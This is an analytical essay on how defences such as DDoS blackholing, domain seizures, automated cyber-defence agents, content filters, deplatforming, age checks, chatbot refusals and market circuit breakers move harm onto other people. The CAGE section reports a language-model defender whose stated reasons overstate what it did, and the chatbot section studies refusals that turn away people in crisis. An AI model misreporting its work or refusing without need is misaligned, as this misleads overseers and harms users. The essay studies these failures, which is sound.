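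This looks like redirection on a small scale, since people who normally used the Amsterdam site had to wait much longer for an answer. But Amsterdam probably also received attack traffic directly, and Moura and colleagues did not know how much went to each site, so they could not work out how much of the delay was due to traffic from London and Frankfurt. Moving to Amsterdam did not always help users either. One group of probes got answers to only about a third of their queries there. Other probes stayed with London throughout and got occasional replies, and keeping the attack traffic in London protected the rest of the system.

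*Pinpointing Delay and Forwarding Anomalies Using Large-Scale Traceroute Measurements* (2016) examined the same attacks by tracing routes across the internet. It found that networks hosting root servers had dropped few packets and credited anycast with limiting the damage. This fits the uneven losses at K-Root, where some sites had serious trouble and others showed nothing unusual.

Some services suffered without being attacked. D-Root's Frankfurt and Sydney sites each lost at least 10% of their probes at the time of the attacks. Two server groups for .nl, the Dutch national domain, were near root servers and received almost no queries during both floods, so other .nl servers had to handle their load. Moura and colleagues suspect that these services shared a building or a network link with a target, but could not prove it from public data.

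Even if they are right, the defenders may not have caused the damage. A flood that fills a shared link harms everybody on it, so the .nl servers might have been harmed even if the defenders had done nothing. They would be victims of redirection only if a root service had moved traffic towards them. This is possible in Frankfurt, which hosted seven of the root services and took in some of K-Root's displaced users. There were no known reports of errors visible to ordinary internet users, because their providers keep copies of most root records and try another root service when one fails to answer.

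### How much blackholing costs

In *Down the Black Hole*, Nawrocki, Blendin and colleagues (2019) measured blackholing for 104 days at a large European internet exchange, where hundreds of networks pass traffic to one another. They counted about 34,000 blackholing events, but only a third followed a surge in traffic that suggested a DDoS attack. According to *Inferring BGP blackholing activity in the internet*, the number of blackholed address ranges rose sixfold between 2014 and 2017.

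A blackhole at an exchange works only if neighbouring networks act on the request, and many don't. For blackholes that covered a single address, which attracted 99.9% of the traffic, the networks dropped only about half of the packets on average. Of the 100 networks that sent the most traffic to these addresses, 32 dropped over 99% of it and 55 dropped less than 1%. The target loses users on the networks that comply, while attack traffic keeps arriving from those that don't. The earlier study found blackholing "highly effective" at dropping traffic, but it used different data.

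To estimate the loss of legitimate traffic, Nawrocki and colleagues identified about 1,000 servers with stable patterns of ordinary use. In 300 events, packets were still arriving for the services those servers normally provided. The worst cases involved up to a million packets, in a sample that captured one packet in 10,000. These figures are upper limits, since some attacks also target a server's ordinary services. They also leave out home users, whose normal traffic varies too much to identify.

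Much of this loss seems avoidable. Many attackers use amplification. They send small requests with a forged return address to other people's servers, which then send large replies to the victim. The replies come from a short list of known services. In 90% of the events with a surge and enough data, a filter based on that list could have replaced the blackhole entirely. The exchange also let operators limit a blackhole to the networks that were carrying the attack, but hardly any did. Some blackholes seem to have stayed in place long after an attack because somebody forgot to remove them.

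*IXmon* (2020) describes a narrower method, in which the exchange blocks one type of traffic from particular networks and lifts the filter as soon as the attack is over. A blackhole looks much worse compared with this kind of filter than compared with doing nothing. Nawrocki and colleagues conclude that operators blackhole mainly to protect their own networks and that keeping the victim reachable is a minor concern.

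### Isolating machines and seizing domains

Defenders also have to deal with attackers who have got inside a network. They may isolate an infected machine or restore it from a clean copy, and *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) says some organisations already have software that does this without a person in the loop. But other people may depend on the machine. Suppose a hospital isolates an infected server that also runs the appointment system for three clinics. If the infection would never have reached the appointment system, the clinics suffer new harm. If it would soon have destroyed their records, the clinics were already at risk, and a day without appointments may be the smaller loss.

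A takedown applies the same idea to infrastructure outside the defender's network. No-IP is an American company whose hostnames let people reach a device even when its numerical address changes. In June 2014, Microsoft persuaded a federal court that No-IP was tolerating malware (iTnews, *Microsoft criticised for heavy-handed No-IP domain seizure*). On 30 June, Microsoft took control of 23 of No-IP's domains (iTnews counted 22). Microsoft said that criminals had used the service to attack more than 7.4 million Windows users (Lemos, 2014, *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*).

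Microsoft planned to block more than 18,400 hostnames that it considered malicious and let all other traffic through. But No-IP's marketing manager told Krebs on Security (2014) that Microsoft's servers could not handle the volume and that legitimate users lost their connections too. She added that only a little more than 2,000 of the listed hostnames were still active. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* reports damage to nearly five million hostnames and to 1.8 million customers' websites and devices. The last users got their service back after nearly a week.

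On these figures, Microsoft's targets made up about 0.4% of the hostnames that went offline. The digital rights group EFF likewise said that 99.6% of the visitors shut out were legitimate. It thought the plan could have worked if Microsoft had had enough capacity. Site 3 in the anycast example fails for the same reason when an operator sends it more traffic than it can handle. But the No-IP outage was new harm, because the malware was not going to disconnect those customers.

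The two companies disagreed about whether the seizure was necessary. In its *Update to Microsoft Takedown*, No-IP complained that Microsoft never contacted it beforehand, although it had a long record of acting on reports of abuse. Microsoft blamed a "technical error" for the outage and later apologised to No-IP's customers. The settlement, quoted in Techdirt's *After Microsoft Returns All Of No-IP's Seized Domains And Settles Lawsuit*, stated that No-IP's owner had not knowingly been involved with the malware.

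Still, MacSurfer's *Microsoft abandons No-IP malware case* reports that, according to the security company Kaspersky Lab, the seizure hampered several botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Calculating a transfer ratio would require a common unit for comparing an infected computer with a week without a connection, and an estimate of how many infections the seizure stopped. The ratio seems unlikely to favour Microsoft's method over asking No-IP to block the 2,000 active names.

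### Attackers who move on and defenders who strike back

A filter that stops an attack leaves the attackers free to use their machines against somebody else. Whether they do depends partly on their motive. An extortionist who will take money from anybody can switch to a less protected company. Nawrocki and colleagues cite a profit margin of up to 95% for a DDoS attack.

Other attackers want to harm a particular victim. Nawrocki and colleagues found more than 2,000 blackholing events that covered home internet connections, and note that attacks on home users arise mainly from disputes in online gaming and attempts to fix matches. Kumari and McPherson describe botnets that keep looking up the target's domain name, so the attack follows the target to a new address. Better protection is less likely to divert these attackers to someone else. A company cannot tell from its own logs how common displacement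 is, because they do not record attacks on other companies.

Striking back at the attacking machines can still displace harm, because those machines usually belong to people other than the attacker. The attacks that Nawrocki and colleagues examined used an average of 1,086 amplifiers across 73 networks. Amplifiers are typically ordinary servers whose owners have left them open to abuse. Attackers may also forge their source addresses, in which case a counterattack would hit a machine that took no part in the attack. A-Root and J-Root together recorded 895 million source addresses during the 2015 floods, which strongly suggests that the senders forged most of them.

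Under the German rules on necessity, the owner of an abused server would be like the owner of a wall that is about to collapse, while the owner of a forged address has no connection to the danger. Computer crime law is stricter. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing or damaging other people's computers without authorisation and contains no exception for victims of an attack. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have given victims a limited defence, but neither passed. A company can defend its own network, but it generally needs the owner's consent or help from the authorities to act beyond it. Microsoft had a court order, but the order did not protect No-IP's customers because the court had heard only Microsoft's side before granting it.

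### Automated defenders in a simulated network

Researchers are now trying to train software to choose these responses. They test it mostly in simulations, because nobody can safely train a defender on live attacks against a working network. A widely used test is CAGE Challenge 4, which a working group of allied defence researchers released in February 2024, according to Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. A team of "blue" agents defends a company's network against a scripted "red" attacker. "Green" agents represent ordinary users and are present on every machine. According to the official guide, *CAGE Challenge 4*, they randomly do local work or try to reach services elsewhere.

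All the rewards are penalties, so the highest possible score is zero. Rice and colleagues found four kinds of penalty, one of which is missing from the guide's reward tables.

| Event | Who bears the harm | In the guide's reward tables? |
|---|---|---|
| A user's local work fails | The user | Yes |
| A user cannot reach a service | The user | Yes |
| The attacker completes an "impact" action | The organisation | Yes |
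| A defender orders a machine to be restored | Anyone using the machine | No |

Because of the two penalties for failed work, a defender can't score well by simply shutting down the network. The fourth is a flat one-point penalty, meant to represent the time the machine is out of use.

Rice and colleagues ran two leading defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, both trained by trial and error. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593 over a 500-step episode. KEEP averaged −191 and H-MARL −131, so both avoided at least 97% of that loss. But KEEP ordered 77 restorations per episode and H-MARL only 37, and in a direct comparison the penalty for restoring accounted for about 40 of the 51 points between them. Fewer than half of KEEP's restorations were correct by its own criterion, so it often took a machine away from its users without a good reason.

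A single score hides this difference because the simulator adds its separate penalties together, and the function that should break the total down by machine does not work. A defender that protects the organisation at its users' expense can therefore get the same score as one that protects users at the organisation's expense. Part of the score also does not represent harm. If an agent is still busy when a new order arrives, the simulator silently ignores the order but still applies the penalty if the order was a restoration. When Rice and colleagues switched off KEEP's check for this, its score fell by almost 100 points, nearly all of it from penalties for restorations that never took place.

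*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) uses language models as the defenders in the same simulation. Rice and colleagues point to a log of 499 of one model's decisions, each with its stated reason. In 101 of them, the model wrote that it was still setting up a decoy but ordered an analysis anyway. To keep it active, its designers had given it no option to wait, and the simulator drops any order that arrives while the agent is busy. Someone who read only the model's explanations would greatly overestimate how much it had done.

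None of these scores counts harm outside the simulated network. The simulation includes a contractor's network, where the attacker starts, so a defender loses points if it cuts the contractor's users off from services they need. But the simulation has no other companies for the attacker to turn to, so displacement always counts as zero.

This omission can change what an agent learns to do. Suppose that leaving an infected machine alone costs 10 points, and that restoring it costs the one-point charge plus 3 points of lost work. An agent that thinks the machine is infected with probability p should restore it when

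10p > 1 + 3

or whenever p is above 0.4. If another company also relies on the machine and would lose the equivalent of 4 points, the right threshold is 0.8. An agent trained without that loss would restore the machine on half the evidence it ought to need.

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2026) proposes scoring agents on the true state of the network, so that researchers can compare agents trained on different rewards. Such a score could also include losses to other companies, but researchers would first have to add those companies to the simulation.

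## Content filtering and who carries the harm after removal

An automated content filter starts with a classifier, a model that scores how likely a post is to be harmful. The filter acts on posts that score above a threshold the platform chooses. It may block a post, down-rank it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human moderator. The affected parties are the readers and the people attacked in the post, whom it would reach without the filter. Removal spares them, but it can also silence writers whom the filter misjudges, send banned users to other sites, and leave moderators to look at the material instead.

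### What the threshold trades

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 500 are hateful, and has to choose between a threshold of 0.8 and one of 0.5.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts removed | 300 | 450 |
| Hateful posts left up | 200 | 50 |
| Harmless posts removed | 95 | 760 |
| Harmless posts left up | 9,405 | 8,740 |

The lower threshold removes 150 more hateful posts and 665 more harmless ones. Both columns use the same classifier, so the platform has only shifted the harm of its mistakes from the people targeted by hateful posts to the people who wrote harmless ones.

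Wrongful removal creates a new harm rather than redirecting an existing one. The writer loses an audience, which is a different kind of harm from the insult the reader faced, and nothing threatened the writer's post until the filter acted. On Graham and Wiener's grid this is a risk transformation, so calculating a transfer ratio requires an exchange rate between the two harms. If a hateful post does five times as much harm as a wrongful removal, the lower threshold adds 665 units of harm and removes 750, for a ratio of 0.89. If it does only four times as much, the ratio rises to 1.11 and the lower threshold adds more harm than it removes.

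Some wrongful removals hurt the people the filter is meant to protect. If somebody answers a racist post by quoting it, the filter may remove the reply and leave the original up, especially if the original avoids slurs. This aggravates the harm, because the target faces the same abuse with one fewer defender than on a platform with no filter.

### Whose posts the filter removes

The best-known evidence that these mistakes fall unevenly comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, in which Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets labelled by crowd workers. It wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Suppose African American English accounts for 1,000 of the 9,500 harmless posts in the example. At these rates, the classifier would flag 463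 of those posts and 765 of the rest, so people who wrote 11% of the harmless posts would suffer 38% of the mistakes. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%), so a platform that checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Part of the bias came from the labels. Among annotators who saw only the text, 42.5% thought the tweets in African American English could offend somebody. When the researchers told annotators the likely dialect, the figure fell to 33.1%. The researchers counted errors against the biased labels, so the true rate of wrongful flags may have been higher than 46.3%.

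Developers also filter the text that language models learn from. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages whose makers had dropped every page containing a word from a blocklist. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. Only 31% of a sample of the excluded pages belonged to clusters that were largely sexual, and other clusters covered medicine and law. The harm falls on people who later use a model trained on little text in their dialect or about their lives, not on the pages' writers, who lost no readers.

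More recent collections have the same gap. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found African American Language, their term for the dialect, in as little as 0.007% of the documents in collections that developers use for training. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep text in white mainstream English. Their work also casts some doubt on the earlier percentages, particularly the 42% figure. All three studies identified the dialect with the same statistical model, and when native speakers checked the texts the model had selected from C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The classifier result has better support, because Sap and colleagues also found that tweets by people who identified themselves as African American were 1.5 times as likely to get the "offensive"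 label.

### Current filters

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested an open toxicity model and found that it still scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English. Commercial filtering services make uneven mistakes too. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five of these services. The services' results differed greatly on a partly synthetic set of statements about minorities, many of which were hateful but contained no slurs.

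| Service | Harmless statements flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% |

OpenAI's service missed fewer harmful statements than Google's and flagged fewer harmless ones, so a platform that switched from Google's to OpenAI's would reduce harm to both readers and writers. A platform that switched from Perspective to OpenAI's would protect far more readers but harm a few more writers. Perspective ranked statements better than its decisions suggest, and a lower threshold would probably have caught many of the harmful ones it missed. Some results were much more extreme than the averages. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. These figures describe older products, since the companies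 gave model dates from 2023.

The most recent comparison, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), covers open models that anyone can run. It tested five systems in 11 languages. Three were guard models, which screen messages to and from a chatbot, and two of these were a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard. The harmless test cases were deliberately difficult and included replies that quoted hate to condemn it. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing.

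| Language | Harmless flagged, small | Harmless flagged, large | Hate missed, small | Hate missed, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.3% | 26.2% | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Arabic | 43.4% | 28.7% | 49.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 22.7% | 19.9% | 72.1% | 77.1% |

In English, the larger model is better for both writers and targets, so replacing the small one mitigates harm. In Arabic and Hindi, the same upgrade spares some writers wrongful removals but leaves more hate speech up. A company that tested the new version only in English would not know that it had shifted harm from writers to targets in the other two languages.

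The third guard model, PolyGuard, has the opposite problem of flagging too much. In English, it missed only 0.7% of the hate but flagged 60.7% of the harmless cases. In Arabic, it missed 15.9% of the hate and flagged 69.0% of the harmless cases. No threshold can make both Arabic error rates low, because the model ranks hateful Arabic messages above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance.

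These rates would be much lower on ordinary traffic, where few harmless messages look like hate. The guard models were also not designed for this task, since they normally classify requests to a chatbot under a broader safety policy. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety software, and they argue for judging messages by what they do rather than by their words. They did not test whether such a system would do better.

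### Where banned communities go

Platforms sometimes ban a whole community instead of judging its posts one by one. In 2015, Reddit closed two forums, one for mocking fat people and the other for racist abuse. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) compared members of the banned forums with similar users of related forums, counting hate words typical of the two banned groups. Members who stayed on Reddit cut their use of these words by about 91% and 81% relative to the comparison users. Many became more active in other Reddit forums, but the use of hate words there did not rise significantly among either the newcomers or the existing users.

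This is good evidence that the ban reduced hate speech on Reddit, although the count would have missed members who invented new insults. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the internet. The researchers found 1,536 usernames from the fat-mocking forum on Voat, a rival site, and concluded that Reddit had made such users "someone else's problem". That number is equivalent to about 7% of the 22,211 members they studied, though it leaves out people who changed their usernames. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* later found that members who moved to Voat were generally less active there than they had been on Reddit. The ban probably displaced some of the abuse, but far from all of it.

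A later study, *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020), followed two Reddit communities to websites they had built. Reddit banned r/Incels in 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in 2020. The study compared the 120 days before each measure with the 120 days after, using more than six million posts. Daily posts fell by 73% in the Incels community and by 55% in the Donald community. People on the new sites posted more often on average, mainly because the keenest members were the ones who had moved. Among users the researchers could match by name, the most active quarter cut their posting by roughly three quarters.

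The content changed less favourably. Among posts in the Donald community that mentioned its usual targets, such as Democrats or leftists, the toxic share rose by 0.9 percentage points, a relative increase of 42%. It then fell by 0.006 percentage points a day, a rate at which the increase would take 150 days to disappear. The Incels community showed no significant change in toxicity.

Fewer posts and a higher toxic share have opposite effects on the number of toxic posts. If posts about these enemies fell in proportion to posts in general, the number of toxic ones would have dropped by about 36% (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64). That drop may not mean less harm, because a smaller and angrier group might organise harassment more effectively, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn, and the victims of harassment need not visit the site. Determining whether harm fell would require records of harassment or violence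 against the people whom the community attacks, not just post counts.

Parler, a social network popular with the far right, is the clearest case of a ban that moved activity elsewhere. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared 344 Parler users with similar users of other fringe networks, all drawn from panels of people who had agreed to let a research company track their browsing. The shutdown raised the chance that a Parler user visited another fringe network on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Activity across all fringe networks, including Parler, did not fall significantly.

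The Reddit and Parler results conflict less than they seem to. The 2020 study covered only each community's new website, so a member who moved to Telegram would have counted as inactive. The Parler study covered ten other networks and recorded reading as well as posting. Parler's users also had ready-made alternatives, whereas Reddit's displaced users had to build theirs or start again on a much smaller site. However, the Parler panel measured visits rather than abuse, and people may visit Gab every day without harming anybody. The six weeks it covered were also a time of unusual political tension.

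Two other findings suggest that bans can concentrate harm. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites research in which users banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active and more toxic on Gab. Harm may also move within one platform. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* links removals with more content from related right-wing communities, though other events at the time could have contributed.

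To show that a ban reduced harm overall, researchers would have to follow the same people across every site they might use and count abusive posts and the people who see them, as well as visits. Criminologists summarise such comparisons in a displacement quotient. To show that harm had become concentrated, researchers would also need to measure abuse per member and per target. A platform can improve the odds that a ban reduces harm by acting before a community is big enough to support its own site, or by acting together with other platforms, and the researchers recommend both.

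### Age checks and sites that ignore them

Since 2023, 25 American states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked visitors from nearly all of those states in response, while two of its biggest competitors ignored the laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) tracked the effect in a panel of about 550,000 internet users. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top sites, 50 were already on sites that never complied. Another 30 continued through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Ten moved to sites that ignored the law, and ten stopped.

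For every hour of use that ended at the sites that restricted access, then, another hour moved elsewhere and three continued as before. Pornhub's own figures for a blocked state would show almost all of this time disappearing. Search data, by contrast, can overstate how many people switched sites. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, found that searches for the main compliant site fell by 51% while searches for a non-compliant one rose by 48.1%. These figures don't show that nearly everyone switched, because the two percentages have different bases and neither measures time.

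The laws exist to protect children, but everyone in the panel was an adult. Brown and colleagues think the behaviour of 18- to 24-year-olds gives some idea of what teenagers do. That is plausible, but it leaves open how children respond to the laws. A child without a VPN might be easier to deter, or might find a site that doesn't check ages.

Britain began enforcing similar rules in July 2025. A *Washington Post* analysis, reported in Gizmodo's *Age Verification Is Driving People to Shadier Porn Sites*, found that compliant sites lost traffic while non-compliant sites gained it. In the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026), 45% of the pornography users polled had visited non-compliant sites. The charity warns that these sites may expose people to more harmful material. However, some of those users may have visited them before the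 rules took effect. Brown and colleagues also saw no meaningful move to obscure sites in the United States.

Age checks also create new harm. Sixteen states explicitly require government identification. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) reports that this requirement exposes adults to surveillance and data breaches and may deter them from viewing lawful material. Attempts to stop displacement can spread the harm further. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) reports that lawmakers are already discussing bans on VPNs, which many employees need to reach their company's network.

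### People who look so that others need not

When a moderator watches a violent video to keep it away from users, this is redirection in the strict sense, because the moderator would not otherwise have seen the video. Unlike the pedestrian on the pavement, the moderator has taken a paid job, but the pay can be very low. Hartmann and colleagues describe companies outsourcing the work to people who earn as little as $1.80 an hour and suffer severe mental health problems. They summarise earlier research and give no rates of illness, so their account shows that the harm exists but not how common it is.

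If the harm from upsetting videos builds up with exposure, counting viewers makes human moderation look better than it is. One moderator sees a video that might have upset 10,000 people, but each of them would have seen only one such video, while the moderator may see thousands.

Automation lets a platform remove obvious cases without anybody looking at them, but it also requires people to read harmful content, because classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. One of the datasets that Sap and colleagues used holds about 100,000 tweets, each labelled by five crowd workers. Roughly 32,000 of the tweets were hateful or abusive, so the workers read abuse about 160,000 times in total. A classifier trained on the dataset could then screen any number of posts, which would make the human exposure per post tiny but would not reduce the harm to the workers who labelled the tweets.

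Human review of a filter's decisions exposes moderators to some of the hateful content again. At the lower threshold in the first example, the filter removed 760 harmless posts and 450 hateful ones. Moderators who checked every removal could restore the harmless posts, but they would have to read the hateful ones to do so. A platform can therefore reduce the new harm to writers by redirecting more harm to moderators. To find out whether automation has made the work safer, researchers would need records of workers' exposure and health from before and after its introduction, including records for the labellers.

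### When a chatbot turns someone away

A guard model's mistakes have a different effect in a chatbot, because a flagged message usually leads to a refusal. When someone asks for help and quotes the abuse they received, their message looks much like the abuser's. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the small Qwen3Guard flagged about two thirds of the replies that quoted or mentioned hate to oppose it. The researchers did not test messages from people in distress, but a filter that reacts to words could easily refuse someone who describes an old suicide attempt and miss someone who says only that they have given away their dog.

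Suppose that a person tells a chatbot late at night that they cannot go on. The chatbot could refuse to discuss it and give the number of a crisis line, or it could give the number and keep talking. To see what matters, suppose the person's risk of serious harm is 10% with no reply and 6% after a supportive conversation. It is 3% if they reach a counsellor, and 12% if the chatbot refuses and they do not call, because they have now been turned away. With p as the chance that they get through, the risks are

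Refusal with a number = 0.03p + 0.12(1 − p)

Conversation with a number = 0.03p + 0.06(1 − p)

If half of the people in this position get through, the average risk is 7.5% after a refusal and 4.5% after a supportive conversation that includes a number. Refusal is better than no reply on average, but it increases the risk for everyone who does not get through. Refusal is better than a supportive conversation without a number only if more than two thirds get through.

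The argument for refusing is that a chatbot may do harm by talking. If the conversation encouraged the person's despair and raised the risk to 15%, refusal would be the safer choice at any value of p below 1. Deciding whether refusal is safer therefore requires evidence of how a particular chatbot behaves in long conversations with vulnerable people, which can't be found in the developer's written rules.

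Whether a referral helps also depends on the service that receives it. Unlike the companies that clean attack traffic, a crisis line may be closed, full or unable to speak the caller's language. If an oversensitive filter sends it thousands of people who are in no danger, callers who would have got through have to wait. The chatbot's log would still record each referral as a safe response. To learn whether referrals helped, a developer would have to find out, with users' consent, how many people reached somebody and how they were afterwards. Connecting the person directly and staying in the conversation until a counsellor answers would probably do more good than displaying a phone number.

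## Financial circuit breakers and loss reallocation

Financial exchanges respond to crashes automatically in two ways. A circuit breaker pauses trading or limits the prices at which people can trade, to give buyers time to return. A reallocation rule determines who bears a loss that has already happened, for example by cancelling trades or closing other traders' profitable positions.

The danger is usually forced trading in a market with hardly anyone on the other side. An investor might hold $10,000 of shares after borrowing $8,000 to buy them. A 15% fall leaves only $500 of the investor's own money, so the broker sells the shares to protect the loan. That sale pushes the price down and forces the next borrower to sell. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, have the same effect. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter,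 2024) compares this kind of spiral to a bank run.

### How exchanges pause trading

| Device | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt, US shares | S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% below the previous close | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, US shares | S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading stops for the day |
| Price band, large US companies | Share price moves 5% from its recent average | Trading stays within the band, with a five-minute pause if nobody trades at the limit |
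| Hourly limit, US energy and metal futures | Price moves 10% within an hour | Trading stops for two minutes |
| Velocity logic, US futures | Price moves a set distance almost instantly | Trading stops for a few seconds |

The market-wide thresholds come from NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). The 7% and 13% halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day. During a halt, people can still enter and cancel orders for NYSE-listed shares. An auction then sets the reopening price.

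Price bands apply to individual shares. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's share that averaged $25 over the past five minutes. Its band is 5%, so nobody may trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the cheapest seller is asking $23.75 and no buyer accepts within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so it limits how fast the price can fall but not how far. Most smaller companies have a 10% band, and both bands are wider for very cheap shares.

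In 2025, American shares entered this 15-second state 97,195 times, and only 11% of those cases led to a pause. The bands currently protect investors only during regular trading hours. The committee was preparing overnight bands because exchanges planned to begin overnight trading in December 2026.

Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes the hourly price limits at the largest American futures exchange, which also halts its stock-index futures when the stock market halts. A separate system, described in CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, imposes the shortest pauses. During a pause, the exchange stops matching orders but lets traders enter, change and cancel them. When a timer runs out, the system calculates the price at which the market would reopen. If that price is still outside a widened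 range, the system extends the pause by another interval, up to a maximum number of times.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The best-known case of a successful pause is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the official investigation. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures, which track the S&P 500 and were worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was programmed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. By 2:45 pm, buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level, and the price had dropped more than 5% in under five minutes.

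At 2:45:28 pm, the exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that the software prevents stop-loss orders from triggering one another. More buyers came in during the pause, and the price stabilised and began to rise soon after trading resumed. The algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51 pm, while prices were rising rapidly. The market could therefore absorb the sales once buyers had returned, and people who had to sell after the pause got a better price than they would have at the bottom.

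This looks like mitigation, although buyers might have come back even without the pause. The price reached its low almost exactly when trading stopped. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery, but it also runs the exchange. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that advisers to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might not be enough next time.

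A second crisis followed in individual shares. The fall in the futures market triggered pauses that many trading firms had built into their own software. Each firm had good reason to stop and check its data, but together they left ordinary sellers with hardly any buyers, and some stop-loss orders went through at a penny a share. The firms withdrew their own money, much as a firefighter might move his own net, so on Woollard's view they allowed the harm rather than did it, though this distinction did not reduce the sellers' losses.

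Afterwards, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from where they had been at 2:40 pm. A person who had sold a $100 share for $39 got it back, while someone who had sold one for $41 lost $59. The prospect of cancellation also makes it riskier to trade in the next crash. A firm that buys a falling share and sells something similar elsewhere to limit its risk could have one trade cancelled and be left with the other. Firms told investigators that this uncertainty affected their willingness to trade.

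Price changes pose a particular problem for the transfer ratio. A pause that saves a seller from accepting $41 for a $100 share also costs a buyer a $59 bargain. If the lost bargain counts as harm, any response that only changes the price of a trade has a ratio of 1, whether the response is good or bad. A more useful measure would count losses relative to what each person had before the crash, along with bankruptcies and other damage that no trader gains from.

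### The rush to sell before a halt

People who need to sell cannot do so during a trading halt, so anyone who expects one has a reason to sell before it starts. In a 1994 model by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, these early sales make the price more volatile and the halt more likely.

For instance, a fund that needs cash today might lose 3% by selling at once. If it waits, it loses nothing if the market stays open but 10% if a halt prevents it from meeting its debts. With p as the chance of a halt, the fund should sell immediately if

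10p > 3

or whenever p is above 30%. Its sale pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises p for everyone else. A fund that would have waited at 25% may now sell too.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found the same "magnet effect" in a more detailed model of the whole market. As prices approach the threshold, volatility rises sharply and trading increases, and the data supported these predictions. According to an earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a circuit breaker also tends to lower share prices in general. Investors may be better or worse off overall, depending on how much of the trading spreads risk among people who want to share it and how much is irrational speculation. Presumably a halt does more good when it interrupts speculation.

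The magnet effect harms people who would have been unharmed without the rule. This is closer to displacement than to redirection, since the harm comes from how other traders respond. An exchange may be able to weaken the effect by changing the trigger. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the effect is weaker when a halt depends on volatility instead of a fixed price.

### What happened in Tokyo, China and New York

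Kenneth Kim and Ghon Rhee published an influential test of price limits in 1997, using data on Tokyo shares from 1989 to 1992. They compared shares that hit their daily limit with shares that moved at least 90% of the way without reaching it. The shares that hit the limit stayed volatile for longer, their prices more often kept moving in the same direction the next day, and trading in them rose while trading in the others fell. This suggests that the limits postponed trading and price changes instead of calming the market. The comparison is imperfect because a share that reaches its limit may have had bigger news than one that stops just short.

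China had a much worse experience with circuit breakers. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt when its main index moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The small gap gave traders a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. On 4 January, the market reached 7% within minutes of reopening after the first halt. On 7 January, it closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The authorities abandoned the breaker after it had tripped on two of its first four days, according to MIT Sloan. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts had failed to stabilise the market, delayed price changes and contributed to volatility.

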